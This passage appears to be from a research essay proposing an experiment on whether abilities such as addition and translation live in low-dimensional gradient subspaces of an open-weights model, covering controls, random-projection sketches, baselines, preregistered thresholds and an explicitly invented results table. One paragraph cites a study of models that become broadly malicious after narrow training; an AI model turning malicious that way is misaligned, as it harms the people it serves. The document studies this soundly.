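None of the studies described so far tests all five claims, and most use different models and tasks. To settle the question, a single study would need to test all five on the same abilities with the same controls. The design below is a proposal, with suggested thresholds and an invented table of results.

The study needs a model with open weights and public checkpoints from throughout its training. One candidate is the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. The calculations here use 8 billion parameters as a round number. A pilot on a 1-billion-parameter model would need about an eighth of the memory.

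### Abilities, datasets and controls

| Ability | Data for finding the directions | Data for testing them | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Computer-generated sums in digits | Word problems by teachers, with numbers in words | Sort the digits of the two numbers |
| English to French | News sentences | Everyday phrases from a phrase book | Put the words of a French news sentence in alphabetical order |
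| Judging arguments | Generated arguments, answered 1 or 2 | Textbook arguments, answered in words | Answer 1 if the conclusion contains "not", otherwise 2 |
| An invented letter cipher | Lists of words | Lines of dialogue | Write the same words backwards |

A finished model can already add, translate and judge arguments to some degree, but it would have to learn the cipher.

Each ability has two datasets because directions found with one template may reflect the template rather than the ability. If directions found with sums in digits also matter for word problems that contain no digits, the template can't be the reason they matter. Each dataset also needs varied examples. Kean and Boix-Adsera built their logic questions by crossing 48 topics with 14 families of wording and 8 forms of argument, and they reserved three families of wording for testing.

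The control tasks have the same layout as the data used to find the directions, but they don't require the ability. For example, the answer to "347 + 586" is 933 in the addition data and 345678 in the control, where the task is to put the digits in ascending order. The two tasks should be about equally hard for the model, since its gradients may differ when it is confident.

Shuffling the answers, so that "347 + 586" comes with the answer to some other sum, would be simpler, but it could make a real addition subspace look like a format subspace. Training on wrong sums would damage addition, and a gradient that damages an ability can lie in the same subspace as one that improves it, because a subspace also contains the opposite of every gradient in it.

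Gradients sometimes match for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun, from a training corpus. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without those sentences to check that the models learned the property from them. Then they looked for the training examples whose gradients best matched the gradient of a test sentence such as "The boy hurt himself". The best matches were relevant on average, but some didn't have the property.

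In one version of the test, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each example's match with the incorrect sentence "The boy hurt herself" from its match with the correct one. This cancels much of what the two sentences share. The proposed study could likewise subtract the gradient for a wrong answer from the gradient for the right one.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging case in *LESS*, a method that selects training data by gradient similarity. Given a Bengali question about a passage, the method chose an English example of a similar task, while methods based on word matching and on activations chose Bengali text from unrelated tasks. But the researchers picked this case by hand, so it is weak evidence about how often gradient similarity reflects the task rather than the surface of the text.

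### Collecting the gradients

For each example, the researchers would compute the gradient only on the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, as Hao and colleagues do, then scale it to length 1. Scaling matters because a long answer's gradient is averaged over many tokens and tends to be smaller. Xia and colleagues found that without scaling, their method favoured short examples and gave much worse results.

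The researchers also have to choose when in training to measure. When Xia and colleagues selected data with gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, the model they then trained averaged 46.2 on three benchmarks, barely above the 46.0 for randomly selected data. When they first trained the model briefly on a random 5% of the data, the average was 49.3. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pretrained model came without the running averages that Adam uses to scale its steps, which the method normally uses. Still, the difference is a good reason to collect gradients both before and after a short warm-up.

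### Compressing them

At two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, and 10,000 would take up 160 TB. Random projection shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers, called a sketch, while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used random projection to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples.

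The toy gradients g = (5, 3, 2) and h = (3, 5, 2) show why it works. Their inner product is 34. Give each of the three parameters a plus or a minus sign, add up each gradient's entries with those signs, and multiply the two totals. Leaving out patterns that only reverse every sign, there are four possibilities:

| Signs | Total for g | Total for h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 10 | 10 | 100 |
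| + + − | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| + − + | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| − + + | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The average product is 34, which is exactly the inner product. Each product contains the terms 5×3, 3×5 and 2×2, always with a plus sign. It also contains cross terms such as 5×5, the first entry of g times the second entry of h, but these cancel in the average because their signs differ from pattern to pattern.

A real gradient has too many possible sign patterns to try them all, but a random sample is enough. With m patterns and gradients of length 1, the typical error in the inner product is about 1/√m, regardless of the number of parameters. For m = 8,192, that is about 0.01. Park and colleagues rely on a result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss, which shows that with enough patterns the errors are probably small for all pairs of gradients at once.

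The sketch is the list of 8,192 totals, each divided by √8,192. At four bytes per number it takes 32 KB, so 10,000 sketches fit in about 330 MB. The signs would fill 8 terabytes at one bit each, so the software generates them as needed instead of storing them.

Xia and colleagues stored gradient sketches for about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints in 17.7 GB, and computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. Selecting data with sketches of only 1,024 numbers worked better than selecting it at random, though longer sketches worked better still. But they used only the gradients of LoRA adapters, which have less than 2% as many parameters as the model. The proposed study has to sketch the whole gradient, because adapters would restrict the possible directions in advance.

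The experimenters also have to decide whether to rescale the gradients as Adam would. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, LESS sketches the plain gradient for examples of the target task and the Adam update for the candidate training data. It would be best to run the main analysis with plain gradients and repeat it with rescaled ones, since a subspace that appears in only one version may be an artifact of the choice of coordinates.

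### What a sketch cannot do

Sketches are enough to estimate cosines, singular values and overlaps, but they introduce a bias. A gradient at right angles to a 100-dimensional subspace will appear to have about 100/8,192 of its squared length, or 1.2%, inside that subspace. For a 1,000-dimensional subspace, the figure is 12%. Large samples also look more concentrated than they are, because the sketches of 10,000 unrelated gradients can't span more than 8,192 dimensions. The researchers should use longer sketches for larger samples and run the same analysis on sketches of random vectors as a baseline.

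Some calculations need more than inner products. Influence functions, for example, estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing, and computing them involves inverting a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that preserving inner products doesn't by itself preserve these estimates.

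A sketch also can't be used to edit a model, because many different gradients have the same 8,192 totals. Training inside a subspace, or removing it, requires the actual directions. These are weighted sums of the gradients, and the weights can be calculated from the sketches. In the toy example, the leading singular direction, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), is g/12 + h/12, and the weights of 1/12 come from the table of inner products alone. For a real model, the researchers would compute every gradient a second time, add it with the right weight to a running total for each direction, and discard it. A hundred directions would take up 1.6 TB, or 200 GB if the model had only 1 billion parameters.

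### Subspaces to compare with

Suppose the researchers have found 100 directions for addition. They should compare these with four other sets of 100:

- random directions, to check whether any subspace would do
- the directions for translation, to check whether any ability's subspace would do
- the directions for sorting digits, to check whether the layout explains the result
- the leading gradient directions for ordinary text, to check whether addition merely uses the directions that everything uses

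Random directions are the easiest baseline to beat. In a space of 8 billion dimensions, 100 of them hold about one 80-millionth of a typical gradient's squared length, so removing them does almost nothing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that become broadly malicious after narrow training, has a milder form of this problem in activation space. Removing a random subspace had only 0.7% of the effect of removing the suspected one, on a measure the researchers had chosen in advance. But they acknowledge that the suspected subspace holds much more of the activations' squared length than a random one does. So the result can't show whether this particular subspace matters or whether removing any heavily used subspace would have the same effect. They also tested only one random subspace.

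Researchers could make the comparison stricter by drawing random directions from the span of the gradients for ordinary text, since the model does use those directions. Each edit that removes directions should move the weights the same distance. When training inside a subspace, researchers should tune the step size separately for each subspace and compare models whose weights have moved equally far.

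A random baseline can also be surprisingly high. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tried to change which of two values a model gave in its answer. A direction built by hand from differences in activations scored 0.583, the same as a random direction. Without that baseline, the score might have looked like partial success. A learned subspace with at most four dimensions gave full control, and it mostly carried over to other kinds of prompt.

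The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which examines 32 public checkpoints of a small Pythia model, compares each result with 20 random controls. Even if the real result beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The proposed study would make at least 20 comparisons (five claims for each of four abilities), so about one would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Correcting for this would lower the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes 399 random draws to reach. That is easy with sketches but impractical when each draw requires training a model. For the training tests, the researchers should rely on large differences between a few runs.

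### Tests that need only gradients

To test whether the gradients for addition are concentrated in a few directions, researchers would find the leading gradient directions for sums written in digits and measure how much of the word problems' gradients lies in them. They would repeat this with samples of 500 to 4,000 sums and with 1 to 1,000 directions. The claim fails if the number of directions needed to capture a given share of the gradients keeps growing with the sample instead of leveling off, or if the directions capture little of the word problems' gradients. If the leading directions for ordinary text capture just as much, the gradients are concentrated, but not in directions specific to addition.

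A subspace that fails this test should still go through the training tests. As an earlier example showed, a shared direction can account for 1% of each gradient's squared length and still produce nearly all of the effect once training averages over many examples.

Testing whether a capability's subspace is stable requires a ceiling and a baseline for overlap. The ceiling is the overlap between subspaces computed from two random halves of the same dataset, which differ only because of sampling noise. The baseline is the overlap between the subspaces for addition and translation. Researchers would then measure how much the subspaces for the same capability overlap across datasets, warm-up runs with different random seeds, and checkpoints. The claim fails if these overlaps are close to the baseline.

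Every prompt needs to contain the same number of worked examples. In their study of activations, Xu and colleagues found that subspaces from different sets of worked examples became more alike as the number of examples rose from 1 to 24. A subspace could therefore look unstable just because the prompts didn't make the task clear.

Models of different sizes have different parameter spaces, so researchers can't measure the overlap between their directions. They can only check whether a larger model needs a similar number of directions and shows the same pattern of results.

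### Tests that change the model

To test whether the addition subspace is sufficient for learning addition, researchers would repeat the random-subspace experiments but restrict training to the 100 addition directions. They would train the model on sums written in digits, test it on sums in digits and on word problems, and compare its improvement with that from unrestricted training. If the improvement is much smaller, the subspace is not sufficient. If other subspaces of the same size work equally well, the addition subspace is sufficient but not special. The directions must come from gradients at the start of training, not from a finished run, because the finished weights already contain a solution.

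To test whether the subspace is necessary for learning, researchers would remove it from every training step. With Adam, they have to remove it from the final update, not just the gradient. Suppose the blocked direction is (1, 1) and the gradient, after projection, is (1, −1). If Adam then divides the second entry by 10, the update becomes (1, −0.1), which moves the model along the blocked direction. If the model learns to add nearly as well without the subspace, then the subspace isn't necessary.

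The public checkpoints make it possible to test whether the subspace is necessary for keeping the ability. Let θ₀ be a checkpoint from before the model could add. Researchers would undo the weight change since θ₀, but only inside the subspace, and test whether the model can still add. If it can, the subspace is not necessary for keeping the ability.

If the score falls, they would retrain the edited model and count the examples it needs to recover. If it needs only 50, while the early checkpoint θ₀ needs 5,000 to reach the same score, the edit mostly hid the ability. But θ₀ is also worse at language in general, which may slow its learning and exaggerate the difference. The cipher provides a fairer comparison, because knowledge of the cipher is nearly the only difference between the models before and after cipher training.

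To test whether abilities occupy distinct subspaces, researchers should remove each subspace in turn and measure how much every ability suffers, recording the results in a table with a row for each subspace and a column for each ability. Zhang and colleagues made a similar table for eight language tasks, but they trained inside the subspaces instead of removing them. Subspaces from small datasets worked better on other tasks than subspaces from large datasets did, so the proposed study should use equally large datasets. The table should also include closely related abilities, such as addition and subtraction, and the change in the model's predictions for ordinary text. The claim that the subspaces are distinct fails if removing the addition subspace harms translation about as much as it harms addition.

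Where differences are small, the researchers can compare the edited and unedited models question by question. Aswal and colleagues do this with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and they correct for the number of tests.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers who choose a cutoff after seeing the results can make almost any subspace look convincing. The thresholds below apply to 100 addition directions found using sums written in digits. Results between the two columns would leave the claim undecided.

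| Claim | Supported if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | They hold at least 70% of the word problems' gradients | They hold less than 30%, or four times as many examples need twice as many directions |
| Sufficiency | Training inside them gives at least 80% of the full gain on word problems | It gives less than 50% |
| Necessity for learning | Training without them gives less than 20% of the full gain | It gives more than 80% |
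| Necessity for keeping | Relearning takes at least 50% as many examples as first learning | It takes less than 10%, or the score never fell |
| Distinctness | No unrelated ability loses more than 10% as many points as addition | Some unrelated ability loses at least 50% as many |
| Stability | The overlap between datasets is at least 70% of that between halves of one | It is less than 30% |

These numbers are judgement calls, and researchers might choose others for a particular use. For example, someone who wants to delete a dangerous ability should require that relearning it take more training. Choosing the number of directions and the list of unrelated abilities in advance is equally important. If a researcher tries 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 directions and reports the best result, they should do the same for the random subspaces.

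### Four possible outcomes

All the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate four possible answers for the 100 addition directions. "Inside" means the share of the gradients' squared length that lies in the subspace.

| Invented measurement | Own subspace | Shared subspace | Format only | No low dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions holding 80% of 1,000 gradients | 60 | 60 | 60 | 700 |
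| Directions holding 80% of 4,000 gradients | 65 | 65 | 65 | 2,800 |
| Word-problem gradients inside | 78% | 80% | 6% | 5% |
| Digit-sorting gradients inside | 7% | 76% | 79% | 5% |
| Translation gradients inside | 3% | 72% | 2% | 4% |
| Gain on word problems, training only inside | 88% | 85% | 9% | 12% |
| Gain on word problems, subspace blocked | 11% | 14% | 97% | 98% |
| Points lost on word problems after removal | 46 | 44 | 2 | 1 |
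| Points lost on translation after removal | 1 | 39 | 0 | 1 |

If addition has its own subspace, directions found using sums written in digits also matter for word problems, but hardly matter for anything else. If the subspace is shared, the directions matter just as much for addition, but they also matter for digit sorting and translation, so testing only addition couldn't distinguish the two cases.

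In the "format only" column, the gradients for sums are as concentrated as in the first two columns, so a researcher who used a single dataset would report a 60-dimensional addition subspace. But those 60 directions also contain most of the digit-sorting gradients and almost none of the word-problem gradients. If the gradients have no low-dimensional subspace, the number of directions needed to capture them grows with the sample, and no test gives a positive result.

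Real results would probably be more mixed. If training worked both inside the subspace and with the subspace removed, the model would have several ways to learn the ability, and blocking one would do little to stop it. If the subspace held most of the gradient but training inside it failed, its directions would resemble the steep directions in image classifiers. Results could also differ between abilities, so that judging arguments might have its own subspace while translation had none.

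### Existing abilities and new ones

A small subspace might be enough only because it triggers an ability the model already has. To detect this, researchers should first give the model ten worked examples in the prompt and train it briefly on the answer format. Only gains beyond the resulting performance would count as learning.

They should then run the sufficiency test on the finished model and on an early checkpoint that can't add even with this help. If 100 directions are enough for the finished model but not for the early checkpoint, they probably trigger addition rather than contain it. If they are enough for both, the case for a low-dimensional ability is much stronger. Each checkpoint needs directions from its own gradients, because the useful directions may change during training.

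The cipher avoids doubts about what the model learned in pretraining, but it contains very little information. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair each letter with another, so specifying one takes 88 bits, or 11 bytes. Even a tiny update could store that, so success in 100 dimensions wouldn't be impressive. The experiment should therefore also include a code book that replaces each word in a list of 1,000 with another from the list, which takes about 8,500 bits to specify. If the code book needs many more directions than the cipher, the number of directions depends on how much the model has to memorize as well as on the kind of ability.

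Another way to create a missing ability is to train a model from scratch on text that lacks it, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. This is feasible only for small models, and it doesn't always work. Misra and Mahowald, whom they cite, removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text, but the models still learned to handle the construction from related phrases. Anyone running this experiment would therefore have to check that the filtered model can't do the task.

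### What researchers have already done

Kean and Boix-Adsera come closest to the full design because they tested sufficiency, necessity and distinctness on the same subspace. But they used a subspace of activations, so their results don't answer the question about gradients. Aswal and colleagues used gradients and random controls, but they took the gradients with respect to activations.

Ponkshe and colleagues have run the most thorough removal tests on weights, and they got similar results for individual layers and for a model with a different kind of safety training. But they took their directions from the weight changes at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on BERT but didn't control for format.

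*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which tries to make models favour a chosen language, sets out several of the same requirements. A subspace should be stable when researchers resample the data, change the family of prompts or switch models. Removing it should eliminate the gain, and editing it alone should reproduce the gain.

None of these studies combines weight gradients for individual examples with a second dataset and a control that matches the format. Starting with the concentration test for addition would take the least compute. It needs about 12,000 gradients, 4,000 each for sums, word problems and digit sorting. Xia and colleagues computed about six adapter gradients per second on one processor. Gradients for the whole model take longer, but even at a hundredth of that speed the job would take just over two days. If the addition directions captured as large a share of the digit-sorting gradients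 as of the word-problem gradients, there would be little reason to run the training tests.
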